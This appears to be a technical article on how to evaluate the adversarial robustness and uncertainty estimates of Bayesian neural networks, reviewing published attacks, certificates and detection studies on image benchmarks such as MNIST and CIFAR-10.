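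In their comparison, an attack made with 100 draws left the BNN with 36.5 per cent accuracy and the infinite mixture with 48.0 per cent. Some of the infinite mixture's apparent advantage may come from a weaker attack, because by the estimates above, 100 draws give the attacker about 99 per cent of the best gain on the BNN but only 88 per cent on the infinite mixture. An evaluator who compares two random networks should choose K separately for each.

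The number of prediction draws made much less difference, as the previous section showed for the FashionMNIST BNN. Increasing the draws from 1 to 100 changed the accuracy under attack of two dropout networks on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.2 points. The infinite mixture was the exception. Its accuracy under attack rose by 3.3 points, but its accuracy on clean images also rose, by 6.6 points.

A noisier prediction is no harder to attack. In the linear example, with a perturbation made on ten draws, the gradient of a single prediction draw has a length of 2.97 and a cosine of 0.25 with the perturbation. For an average over 100 prediction draws, the length is 1.04 and the cosine is 0.72. The product of length and cosine, which determines how far the loss rises, is 0.75 in both cases. With fewer prediction draws, the perturbation points further from the ideal direction, but the network is also more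 sensitive to changes in the input.

In the linear case, an attack that uses infinitely many draws has the same average effect on a Bayesian network as on an ordinary network whose gradient equals the Bayesian network's mean gradient. This follows from Däubener and Fischer's own calculation, since the average product of length and cosine equals the length of the mean gradient, as it would for the ordinary network. The prediction draws still vary, so the angle never reaches zero, but this only makes individual predictions less predictable. The result weakens Däubener and Fischer's conclusion that randomness keeps some of its protective effect even if the attacker takes infinitely many draws.

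### Attacking each draw separately

Any attack for ordinary networks works on a single draw, and repeating it over many draws estimates how much of the posterior is vulnerable. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned this into a statistical test. For a given image, let p be the probability that a network sampled from the posterior has an adversarial example within the radius. The estimate from n sampled networks is

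p̂ = (number of networks with an adversarial example) / n

Each network gives a yes or a no, so p̂ is an ordinary sample proportion. If the draws are independent, the estimate is within θ of p with probability at least 1 − γ whenever

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any value of p. At 95 per cent confidence, 100 draws estimate p to within 0.14, and an estimate within 0.05 needs 738 draws. Cardelli and colleagues set both θ and γ to 0.075, which needs 292 draws.

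They reduced this number by updating the requirement after each draw. If nearly all networks so far have given the same answer, p is probably close to 0 or 1, where a proportion varies less and a tighter bound applies. With their settings, the test needed at most 171 draws when it put p below 0.1, and at most 181 when it put p above 0.9. The savings matter because the test took an average of 120 seconds per image in their MNIST experiments.

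The same idea gives a much tighter bound when every attack fails. With 100 independent draws, p is then below 0.03 with 95 per cent confidence, compared with a margin of ±0.14.

The calculation covers the error from sampling the posterior but not the chance that an attack misses an adversarial example. With FGSM or PGD, p̂ estimates how often that attack succeeds, which is at most the share of networks that are vulnerable. Cardelli and colleagues also used a formal verification method that finds the worst case for each network, but it was so slow that they let only a small part of each image change. Their guarantee also assumes independent draws, and 292 successive HMC draws carry less information than 292 independent ones.

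A confidence level for one image doesn't hold for 100 images at once. To be 95 per cent confident that all 100 estimates of p are within ±0.05, the evaluator needs 1,659 draws instead of 738. Estimating only the average of p over the images still takes 738 draws, because the evaluator can attack every image on the same draws and record one percentage per draw.

### What separate attacks have found

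Cardelli and colleagues compared HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and on two classes of German traffic signs. For 50 MNIST images, they estimated the probability that a sampled network resists PGD. With dropout, most estimates were close to 0 or 1, so for most images either nearly all dropout masks resisted the attack or nearly all failed. HMC gave more intermediate estimates, and variational inference fell between HMC and dropout. The dropout network consistently resisted weak attacks, but HMC held up relatively better against strong ones.

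An evaluator therefore learns more from attacking one fixed draw of a dropout network than one of an HMC network. Even if every draw fails, each may fail under a different perturbation, so the averaged prediction needs a separate test. The HMC network also classified only about 87 per cent of clean images correctly, which is poor for MNIST, and its results may not carry over to better classifiers.

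To find out whether the draws share adversarial examples, one can attack ten draws separately and test each perturbation on the other nine. The 90 results per image show how often a perturbation transfers between draws. If the separate attacks succeed but their perturbations hardly ever transfer, an attack on a small fixed ensemble will overfit badly to the draws in it.

Arnstad and colleagues ran separate FGSM attacks on HMC draws to compare priors on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per tumour. Their BNNs had only 16 hidden units. Following the definitions of Cardelli and colleagues, they called an outcome "safe" if no draw changed its label, "unsafe" if every draw did, and "partially safe" otherwise. Three of the priors, the horseshoe and two new ones, push unimportant weights towards zero. The new priors use a Dirichlet distribution to divide a fixed amount of variance among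 the weights entering each unit.

| Prior | Safe | Partially safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.583 | 0.270 | 0.147 |
| Horseshoe | 0.583 | 0.395 | 0.022 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 0.627 | 0.340 | 0.033 |
| Dirichlet Student's t | 0.761 | 0.211 | 0.029 |

The Dirichlet Student's t prior has the largest safe share, and the Gaussian prior has by far the largest unsafe share. But the attack was a single FGSM step, so a stronger attack would probably move some outcomes out of the safe group.

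The categories also depend on the number of draws, which the paper gives as 100 in the text and 4,000 in a caption. If 1 per cent of the posterior is vulnerable for some tumour, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 independent draws changes its label and the outcome counts as safe. With 4,000 draws, that chance is practically zero. Reporting the estimated share of vulnerable draws, with its margin of error, would avoid this problem.

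### Guarantees instead of attacks

Wicker and colleagues avoid sampling error by computing guaranteed bounds on probabilistic robustness. They draw a small box in weight space around each set of sampled weights, then compute limits on the outputs of every network in the box for every input within the radius. If those limits prove that the whole box is robust, its posterior probability counts towards the lower bound. Boxes that they can prove unsafe give an upper bound in the same way.

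They bound the averaged prediction to assess decision robustness. For one image of a speed limit sign, they proved that the correct class keeps an averaged probability of at least 0.81 under every perturbation of up to 2/255 per pixel, so no attack within that limit can succeed against the averaged prediction, whether it uses fixed draws or fresh ones.

Such bounds complement attacks on separate draws. If PGD breaks 30 per cent of the posterior and a certificate proves 50 per cent of it robust, the vulnerable share lies between 30 and 50 per cent, apart from sampling error in the 30 per cent estimate. This range can be wide, though better algorithms are narrowing it. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) reports bounds up to 40 per cent tighter than earlier ones on benchmarks that include MNIST and CIFAR-10.

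Certificates are still hard to obtain for large networks and large perturbations. Wicker and colleagues certified convolutional networks with 471,000 parameters on traffic signs, but the bounds were informative only after adversarial training. Feng and colleagues note that such guarantees apply only to perturbations much smaller than the usual attack radii, so evaluators still have to rely on attacks at those radii.

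## What the result proves about the original network

An attack on the deterministic version produces perturbed images. What these images prove about the BNN depends on how the BNN itself classifies them.

### The deciding test

The evaluator should score every perturbation on the original BNN, including those that failed on the deterministic version, because some of them may fool the BNN anyway. The test has four steps:

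1. Classify the clean images with the BNN and note which ones it gets right.
2. Check that each perturbed image lies within the radius of its original and has valid pixel values.
3. Classify each perturbed image with fresh draws, using as many as the BNN uses for its ordinary predictions.
4. Repeat the classification with new sets of draws, for instance 20 times, and record how often the BNN gets each image right.

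The average accuracy over the repeats is the BNN's robust accuracy under this attack, and the standard deviation shows how much it depends on the draws. The choice of test images adds another error, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points at 40 per cent accuracy on 1,000 images. That is nearly four times the standard deviation Däubener and Fischer found between sets of 100 draws. The repeats matter more when a BNN predicts with only a few draws. They also identify images so close to a class boundary that the predicted class changes from one set of draws to the next.

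Results from different attacks can be combined by counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose a BNN gets 950 of 1,000 clean images right, PGD on the BNN breaks 250 of them, and the perturbations from the deterministic version break 400. If 200 images fall to both attacks, together they break 450, so robust accuracy is at most 50 per cent. PGD on the BNN alone would have given a limit of 70 per cent, and the deterministic version's perturbations alone 55 per cent. As before, if several perturbations are tried on one image, the best one has to be scored again on new draws.

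The random-sign attack again serves as a control. If it breaks nearly as many images, attacking the deterministic version has contributed almost nothing.

### Reading the outcome

| Deterministic version | BNN on fresh draws | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Breaks | The earlier robustness figure was too high. | Report the lower figure and continue the attack on the BNN from these perturbations. |
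| Breaks | Holds | The result is open. The perturbations may be specific to the deterministic version, or averaging may really protect the BNN. | Try more draws, a warm start and gradient-free attacks. |
| Holds | Holds | The attack is the first suspect. | Test the attack, then look for a source of real robustness, such as adversarial training. |
| Holds | Breaks | The earlier figure was too high, and the deterministic version is a poor model of the BNN. | Report the lower figure and build a closer version. |

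Most evaluations will produce a mixture, with some images in each row.

If adversarial examples found on the deterministic version also fool the original network, the earlier estimate of its robustness was too high. Randomness may not be the reason, because the new attack may have used a better loss or step size. To attribute the overestimate to randomness, the evaluator has to run both attacks with the same loss, radius and number of steps.

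If the examples don't transfer, it helps to find out where they stop working. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises checking first that an attack on a randomised defence succeeds with the randomness fixed, then bringing the randomness back slowly. With a Gaussian posterior, the evaluator can scale the variance from zero up to its full value and test the same perturbations at each stage. With stored HMC draws, the evaluator can instead increase the number of draws in the fixed ensemble. If success drops sharply at some stage, that is the place to restart the attack.

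### How averaging can protect a network

A failed transfer doesn't have to mean that something is hiding the gradient. Take nine linear classifiers that all classify an image correctly. Classifier k gives the right answer as long as its margin is positive, and a perturbation δ changes the margin to

mₖ(δ) = 1 + gₖ · δ

Each gradient gₖ has length 1, and the nine gradients are perpendicular to one another. The shortest perturbation that brings one classifier to its boundary is −gₖ, which has an L₂ length of 1. For the average of the nine margins,

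m̄(δ) = 1 + ḡ · δ, where ḡ = (1/9) Σₖ gₖ and ‖ḡ‖₂ = √9 / 9 = 1/3

The average gradient ḡ is only a third as long as each individual classifier's gradient, so the averaged margin reaches zero at a radius of 3. Each classifier on its own fails at a radius of 1. The average gradient is not masked, because an attacker who follows it goes straight to the averaged classifier's nearest failure.

If an evaluator fixed one of these classifiers, a perturbation of radius 1 would break it but leave the averaged margin at 0.89. A fixed ensemble of four breaks at radius 2, and that perturbation leaves the averaged margin at 0.56. In both cases, the adversarial examples fail to transfer because the average really is more robust. The posterior-mean network would give the right answer here, because averaging linear classifiers produces the linear classifier with the mean weights.

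The protection depends on what the BNN averages. If each classifier is extremely confident, averaging probabilities comes close to taking a majority vote. The attacker then needs to flip only five of the nine classifiers, which takes a radius of √5, or about 2.2.

The protection from averaging also depends on the norm. Most BNN evaluations use the L∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel separately, and under this norm perpendicular gradients don't guarantee any protection. Suppose each of the nine classifiers uses its own group of pixels. Their gradients are perpendicular, but the attacker can change all nine groups by the full amount at once, so the average fails at the same radius as a single classifier. If every classifier instead uses all the pixels equally, with random signs, the average fails only at a radius about 3.7 times as large.

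These examples show that the probabilistic robustness of sampled networks differs from the decision robustness of the averaged prediction. In the nine-classifier example, the averaged decision is robust at radius 2 although no sampled network is. If every sampled network ranks the correct class first throughout the allowed region, the average does too, but a large majority doing so does not guarantee this. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, 90 per cent of the sampled networks give the correct class a probability of 0.51 at some perturbed image and the other 10 per cent give it zero. The average is about 0.46, so the averaged decision is wrong even though most of the networks are right.

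### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that Bayesian averaging produces this kind of cancellation by itself. For example, a small classifier with two inputs might give the correct class the probability σ(x₁ + a·x₂), where σ is the sigmoid and a is an unknown weight. If x₂ is zero in all the training data, the data contain no information about a, so its posterior is the same as its prior, say a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

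At the input (1, 0), an attacker can break a sampled network with a = 2 by moving x₂ to −0.5, and one with a = −2 by moving x₂ to +0.5. The slopes in the x₂ direction average to zero over the posterior. The averaged probability of the correct class is 0.73 at the clean input and falls to about 0.61 when x₂ is 3. It approaches 0.5 as x₂ grows but never drops below it, so no change to x₂ alone can flip the BNN's decision.

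The theorem extends this to neural networks under strong assumptions. The data lie on a smooth surface, the data manifold, with fewer dimensions than the input space. The networks are infinitely wide and fully trained on unlimited data, the prior is uninformative, and the BNN averages over the true posterior. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every network in the posterior has zero loss everywhere on the surface, so its loss has no slope along the surface. Any remaining gradient points away from it.
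2. The training data don't determine how a network behaves off the surface. For every network with an off-surface gradient v at some image, there is another that agrees with it on all the data and has gradient −v.
3. The two networks fit the data equally well, so they have equal weight in the posterior and their gradients cancel.

Each sampled network can still have a large gradient and break easily. Only the expected gradient vanishes.

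Bortolussi and colleagues later wrote that the 2020 paper had proved that the opposite network exists but had only conjectured that the cancellation occurs in BNNs. The existence of an opposite network does not guarantee cancellation. If networks with gradient v made up 90 per cent of the posterior and their opposites, with gradient −v, made up 10 per cent, the average gradient would be 0.8v.

Their own proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with independent Gaussian priors is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean prediction is a weighted sum over the training inputs xᵢ,

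mean at x = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the kernel K measures how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. Take a kernel of the form K(x, xᵢ) = g(x · xᵢ), and let v be a direction perpendicular to all the data. The slope of the mean in that direction is

Σᵢ cᵢ g′(x · xᵢ) (v · xᵢ) = 0

because v · xᵢ is zero for every training input. The kernels of wide BNNs have extra terms for the lengths of the inputs, which vanish for the same reason. This proof works for any number of training examples, and Bortolussi and colleagues extend it to classification. In return, it needs the data to lie on a flat surface, a linear subspace, so that one direction is perpendicular to all of them. On a curved surface they expect the cancellation to hold approximately.

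MNIST meets the flatness condition at some pixels near the border, which are black in every training image. A sampled network has essentially random weights on those pixels, and an attacker can exploit them by brightening the border. Averaging over the posterior tends to cancel the effect of these weights. MNIST does not meet the condition at the pixels that form the digits, because the images vary there in complicated, curved ways.

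Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the slope at the clean image, and a zero slope there doesn't rule out an adversarial example nearby. For example, an averaged margin of 1 − x₂² has zero slope at x₂ = 0 but becomes negative beyond x₂ = 1. FGSM would fail on it, but PGD from a random starting point would succeed. A vanishing gradient can therefore occur when the network is really protected, as in the sigmoid example, or when it has a weakness that gradient attacks miss if they start from the clean image.

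### How closely finite networks fit the theorem

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the cancellation on a regression problem with two inputs, whose data all lie on the line x₁ = x₂. They measured the average size of the slope perpendicular to that line at 70 points on it. The table compares HMC, with a likelihood noise level of 0.4, to ordinary training.

| Hidden units | HMC | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
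| 16 | 0.056 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.123 |

With 512 units, the BNN's perpendicular slope is about a ninth of the ordinary network's and about 1 per cent of its own slope along the line. The decline with width isn't perfectly steady, and ordinary networks also improve as they get wider. The slope also depends on the noise level, and at a level of 0.1 the 512-unit BNN has a perpendicular slope of 0.048. So the effect appears in finite networks, at least on a problem simple enough for HMC to work well.

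The evidence from images is weaker. Both papers found that the average gradient on MNIST and FashionMNIST shrinks as they include more posterior draws. Some shrinkage would occur in any BNN, though, because averaging always reduces the random part of the gradient. What counts is whether the average settles at zero or at a small nonzero vector. An evaluator can estimate the squared length of the true mean gradient without this bias by averaging two separate groups of draws, A and B, and multiplying the results:

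E[ ḡ_A · ḡ_B ] = ‖E[g]‖²

The random parts of the two groups are independent, so they contribute nothing on average.

Both papers acknowledge that an extremely small mean gradient could still guide an attack if its signs are meaningful. The BNNs used in the gradient measurements also did not meet the zero-loss assumption, since their accuracy was about 95 per cent on MNIST and 89 to 92 per cent on FashionMNIST.

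Feng and colleagues accept the theorem about infinite networks, but say that the infinite-limit analysis doesn't seem to support the reported robustness of real networks. Their corrected attacks broke the MNIST networks in question. Because the theorem can be sound even if the experiment on finite networks was flawed, each BNN still has to be checked separately.

### Gradient-free attacks

If exact gradients fail, the evaluator can look for adversarial examples without them. Some gradient-free attacks use the class probabilities and others only the predicted label. ZOO, which Bortolussi and colleagues used, works one pixel at a time:

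slope for pixel i ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ is an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere, and h is the size of the change. A full gradient for an MNIST image takes 1,568 evaluations of the loss, or 156,800 network passes if each evaluation averages 100 draws.

Bortolussi and colleagues ran ZOO on their most accurate MNIST and FashionMNIST networks. HMC networks resisted it best, followed by variational networks and then ordinary ones. The researchers measured how far the attack moved the class probabilities, not how often it changed the label, and they used different radii for the three kinds of network. Their results therefore don't show how the networks' robust accuracy compares at a common radius.

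The larger problem is that ZOO approximates the same gradient that should vanish under the theorem. If the average slope at the clean image is zero, small changes to single pixels won't reveal a direction for the attack either. Bortolussi and colleagues say that vanishing gradients may increase robustness to certain gradient-free attacks. ZOO can get around code that computes gradients incorrectly, so its result is useful evidence against that fault, but it can't show that no adversarial example exists further away.

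Attacks that make large changes to the input, such as Square Attack, are a better complement because they can cross a flat region of the loss. The evaluator can run them on a fixed ensemble, then test the resulting inputs on the BNN with newly sampled weights.

### Other defences with the randomness removed

The same question arises for defences that add random noise to the input. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) fixed the noise in three such defences and attacked the random and fixed versions with PGD on CIFAR-10. The noise patterns correspond to posterior draws in a BNN.

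Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With about five or more copies, it had essentially the same robust accuracy whether the noise was random or fixed. The original defence used far more copies, 100. A second defence adds noise to an image, then cleans it with an energy-based model, a network that scores how plausible an image is. This defence was almost equally robust with fixed and random noise, even when it cleaned only one noisy copy.

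DiffPure also adds noise and removes it, along with the attacker's perturbation, using a diffusion model. Here the randomness made a visible difference:

| Noise in DiffPure | Robust accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67 |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83 |
| New noise every time | 88 |

Rotating among three noise patterns was enough to match the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning, which doesn't need randomness. That is a fair conclusion about the 67 points that remained when the noise was fixed, but fixing it removed 21 points.

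The 21-point difference may exist because an attacker who doesn't know the noise faces a harder task, or only because the changing noise disrupted PGD. Testing the random version on perturbations made with one fixed noise pattern would distinguish between these explanations. Lucas and colleagues attacked the versions separately, so their figures don't settle the question. For the same reason, 67 per cent is the accuracy of the fixed version, not a corrected figure for the original DiffPure.

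The smoothing result is encouraging for BNNs because a small fixed ensemble there gives nearly the same robust accuracy as the random original. DiffPure shows how misleading a single fixed draw can be. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence also evaluate a deterministic version of it.

### Attackers who try again

Randomness can also help the attacker. If a classifier draws new random values for every query, someone who needs only one wrong answer can submit the same image again and again. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers correctly on one try. The probability that it is right on all N independent tries is

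p^N

If a Bayesian network classifies an adversarial input correctly with probability p = 0.99 on each independent try, the probability that it does so on all 100 tries is 37 per cent. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating the input.

Lucas and colleagues measured this for randomised smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping them into separate predictions. Even with 100 copies per prediction, accuracy fell below the fixed version's as the number of tries grew. They state that p^N can never exceed the fixed version's accuracy, but this holds only on average over images, because a fixed version can by chance always get a particular image wrong when the random version would usually get it right.

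How much repeated tries help an attacker against a BNN depends on how many draws the BNN averages for each prediction. Suppose an attack lowers the average probability of the correct class to 0.55 in a two-class problem, and single draws vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 draws per prediction, the BNN is wrong on about 5 per cent of queries, and an attacker who tries 20 times has a 62 per cent chance of at least one success. With ten draws, the BNN is wrong on about 30 per cent of queries, and at least one of 20 tries almost always succeeds.

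From the repeats already run in the deciding test, the evaluator can report both the average accuracy for a single try and the share of images that the BNN gets right on all 20 tries. Which figure matters depends on whether a real attacker could query the BNN repeatedly.

A deployer can prevent this by using the same draws for every query, but must then assume that an attacker may learn them. Carlini and colleagues accept new randomness for each prediction as a legitimate secret if its distribution is public. A secret should be easy to replace, and attackers should not be able to extract it by querying the system. Every answer from a fixed ensemble depends on the same stored weights and reveals something about them, so the evaluator should give the attacker those weights.

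### When the deterministic version holds

If the attack fails on a deterministic version of the BNN, randomness can't be the reason. The evaluator should first run the same code on a network with the same architecture and standard training, where PGD should reduce accuracy to nearly zero at the usual radii. If the attack fails there too, the attack is faulty. If it succeeds, saturated outputs or some other peculiarity of the BNN's weights may still be blocking the gradient.

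Lucas and colleagues propose a grid search to detect such blocking. It tests evenly spaced points within the radius along a few perpendicular directions in the input space. They then run PGD and a random search restricted to the same directions. If the grid finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, the gradients are misleading. This works only on a deterministic network, since otherwise the same point could be adversarial on one test and not on the next.

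The tests used an undefended network and one with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence already known to obfuscate gradients. The searches covered one to six dimensions at an L₂ radius of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of vulnerable images that each method found, out of all those that any method found.

| Network | Grid | Random search | PGD, one run | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
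| k-Winners-Take-All | 95 | 88 | 63 | 91 |

Twenty runs of PGD found every vulnerable image on the undefended network but missed 9 per cent on the defended one. In six dimensions they missed 17 per cent, while the grid search found them all. The grid has 2,601 points in two dimensions, with 51 values per dimension, and 531,441 in six, with nine values per dimension. On a fixed ensemble of ten draws, the two-dimensional search takes about 26,000 network passes per image. The search covers only a thin slice of the space around the image, so it can test the gradients but can't establish robustness.

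If the attack passes these tests and the network still resists it, real robustness is the more likely explanation, and something in the training method should account for it. Feng and colleagues write that only results from adversarial training have held up over time at the usual attack strengths. They also criticise existing Bayesian versions of adversarial training for departing from proper Bayesian inference and for testing only accuracy.

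Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, try to put adversarial training on a Bayesian footing. They treat the attack as random and let each training label depend on an attacked input x′ᵢ in place of the clean input xᵢ. The posterior over the weights becomes

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) Πᵢ E[ p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ, θ) ]

where the average is over possible attacks on xᵢ. With a single worst-case attack and a single set of weights, this reduces to ordinary adversarial training. A BNN trained in this way has a plausible source of robustness. For a BNN trained on clean data alone, Arce and colleagues point to published attacks as evidence that Bayesian methods don't guarantee robustness, so a surprising result calls for further attacks.

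### Certificates for random predictors

Even if many attacks fail, a better one might succeed. A certificate rules out successful attacks within a proven lower bound on robustness. The bounds of Wicker and colleagues apply to the BNN itself but become uninformative at large radii. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) develop a different kind of certificate for predictors with random parameters, which by their definition include BNNs.

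Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input and samples the weights at the same time. Suppose the output then falls in some acceptable region with probability at least p. After any change to the input with an L₂ length of at most r, that probability is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. If p is 0.99, the guarantee is 0.91 for a change as long as σ and 0.63 for one twice as long. In practice the method estimates p from samples, so the bound holds with a chosen level of confidence. The weights can stay random throughout, and no attack or gradient is involved.

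The method is for regression, where averaging the sampled outputs can produce an answer unlike any of them. For example, a driver may turn before an oncoming car or wait for it to pass, but the average of those two paths matches neither. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore group similar outputs and average within each group. They tested the method on a traffic predictor and a controller for a quadrotor drone.

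The main limitation for an evaluator is that the certificate covers the smoothed predictor, not the original network. The radius is also small by the standards of image attacks. An L₂ guarantee of radius r covers changes of up to r/√d per pixel in an image with d pixels. For MNIST, a radius of 1 allows each pixel to change by 0.036, compared with the usual attack radius of 0.3.

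## Why one fixed network cannot test uncertainty estimates

A BNN can estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, and many users rely on this to flag inputs that a person should check. An attacker then has to cause a wrong label without the input being flagged, or cause good inputs to be flagged. An evaluation must therefore test the uncertainty estimates as well as the labels, but removing the randomness from a BNN can remove part of the estimated uncertainty.

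### The two parts of a BNN's uncertainty

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Feng and colleagues split the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts:

H( E[p(y | x, θ)] ) = E[ H(p(y | x, θ)) ] + I(y; θ)

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected data uncertainty, which is the average entropy of the individual draws' predictions. It is high for an ambiguous image, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The last term measures epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the label and the weights. It is high when posterior draws confidently give different answers.

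With a single set of weights θ*, the average prediction is that network's prediction, and the average entropy is its entropy. So

I = H(p(y | x, θ*)) − H(p(y | x, θ*)) = 0

for every input, attacked or not. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, make the same point, and their results table has no mutual information scores for the deterministic network.

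Suppose a BNN with two posterior draws classifies images as cats or dogs. The table gives the probability of "cat" for two images of cats, and for the first image after an attack. Entropies use natural logarithms.

| Image | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Average | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
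| Second image | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First image, attacked | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

The clean images have the same total uncertainty, but only the first has any mutual information. An evaluator who kept only draw 1 would measure a total uncertainty of 0.325 for the first image and miss the disagreement between draws. If the draws differ only in their last layer, the posterior-mean network averages their logits of 2.2 and −2.2 to zero and predicts 50 per cent. This prediction has the correct total uncertainty, but all of it counts as data uncertainty, so the first image looks just like the second.

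The posterior-mean network also generally gets the total uncertainty wrong. In the earlier sigmoid example, its probability of 0.88 has an entropy of 0.37, while the BNN's 0.78 has an entropy of 0.53, so a rejection threshold chosen for one would be wrong for the other.

### What a fixed ensemble keeps

The mutual information of a fixed ensemble of two or more draws is an estimate of the BNN's. The estimate is too low on average, because a small set of draws can give similar predictions by chance. Suppose half the posterior gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1. The true mutual information is 0.368. Two random draws come from the same half 50 per cent of the time, and then the estimate is zero, so its average is 0.184. With ten draws the average is about 0.335. An evaluator should therefore use the same number of draws when comparing clean and attacked images.

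Mutual information cannot exceed total uncertainty, because data uncertainty can't be negative. Smith and Gal point out that an attack that makes the averaged prediction very confident therefore makes mutual information small too. But an attacker can lower mutual information without making the BNN confident. If both draws in the example give "cat" a probability of 0.49, the label is wrong and mutual information is zero, though total uncertainty is almost at its maximum. A detector that withstands attacks on total uncertainty may still fail when the attacker targets mutual information.

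### PGD+ and selective accuracy

Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to fool the classifier and its detector together. The first 40 steps push the image away from the BNN's predicted label. The next 40 steps start from the resulting image and lower the total uncertainty, while the projection keeps the image within the radius of the original.

The order matters because entropy falls as the probabilities in a two-class prediction move away from 0.5 in either direction. Lowering the entropy makes the BNN more confident in the right answer if the correct class has a probability of 0.7, but more confident in the wrong one if an earlier phase has reduced that probability to 0.3. Feng and colleagues found that PGD+ was stronger than both 80 steps against the label alone and an attack on a weighted sum of the two objectives.

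To score a detector, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest. Average selective accuracy is the mean of that accuracy over rejection rates from 0 to 99 per cent. They give 87.5 per cent as the best score, 50 per cent as the score for random rejection and 12.5 per cent as the worst, assuming that the BNN classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one incorrectly.

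The best and worst figures also rely on a straight-line approximation of how accuracy changes as the rejection rate grows. When a perfect detector has rejected a share r of all the images, all of them attacked, the accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r). The exact limits are about 84.7 and 15.3 per cent, so a detector that scores 15.3 per cent rejects every good image before any bad one.

The table gives average selective accuracy in per cent. The last two columns cover a related test, in which half the images come from another dataset and the detector should reject them.

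| Dataset and inference method | PGD | PGD+ | Other dataset, no attack | Other dataset, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, mean-field variational | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| MNIST, function-space variational | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 47.7 | 41.3 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
| FashionMNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 31.9 | 28.9 | 77.1 | 21.4 |
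| FashionMNIST, mean-field variational | 30.7 | 24.9 | 75.3 | 16.8 |
| FashionMNIST, function-space variational | 30.9 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 22.9 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, mean-field variational | 19.8 | 19.9 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space variational | 20.8 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

Ordinary PGD already caused most of the drop in the score, although it targeted only the label. Pushing an image deep into the wrong class also makes the BNN confident. The second phase of PGD+ had the largest effect on function-space variational inference on MNIST, lowering the score by another 21 points.

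HMC is the exception on MNIST, where its scores of 63.2 and 60.2 per cent are better than random rejection. Its detector was therefore still somewhat useful under attack, and Feng and colleagues exaggerate when they describe every method as close to the minimum. On FashionMNIST, HMC did worse than random rejection.

It isn't clear why HMC did better on MNIST. Its draws may represent the posterior more faithfully. Another possible reason is that the HMC network was trained on only 10,000 images, according to the appendix, and less data usually leaves a wider posterior with more disagreement between draws. (That network's accuracy is about 96 per cent in the appendix but 99.26 in the main results, so the two may describe different networks.) The attack's gradient may also have been too noisy because it used only ten draws per step. Attacking all 100 stored HMC draws as a fixed ensemble would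 test this last explanation.

In the test with another dataset, Feng and colleagues paired MNIST with FashionMNIST, FashionMNIST with MNIST, and CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers. They attacked only the images from the second dataset in each pair, lowering the model's uncertainty about them. On CIFAR-10, the scores of all three detectors fell from nearly 80 per cent to the bottom of the scale. FGSM, which takes a single step, left the same detectors at 73 to 78 per cent, so testing with only a weak attack would have made them look almost unaffected.

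### The errors in the 2018 detection study

Smith and Gal had reported that mutual information could detect adversarial images of cats and dogs. Their BNN used 20 dropout passes per image. The detector had to separate adversarial images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image has higher uncertainty than a random one from the mixture, so guessing scores 0.5. Under an iterative attack with a radius of 5/255, mutual information scored 0.73 and total entropy scored 0.07.

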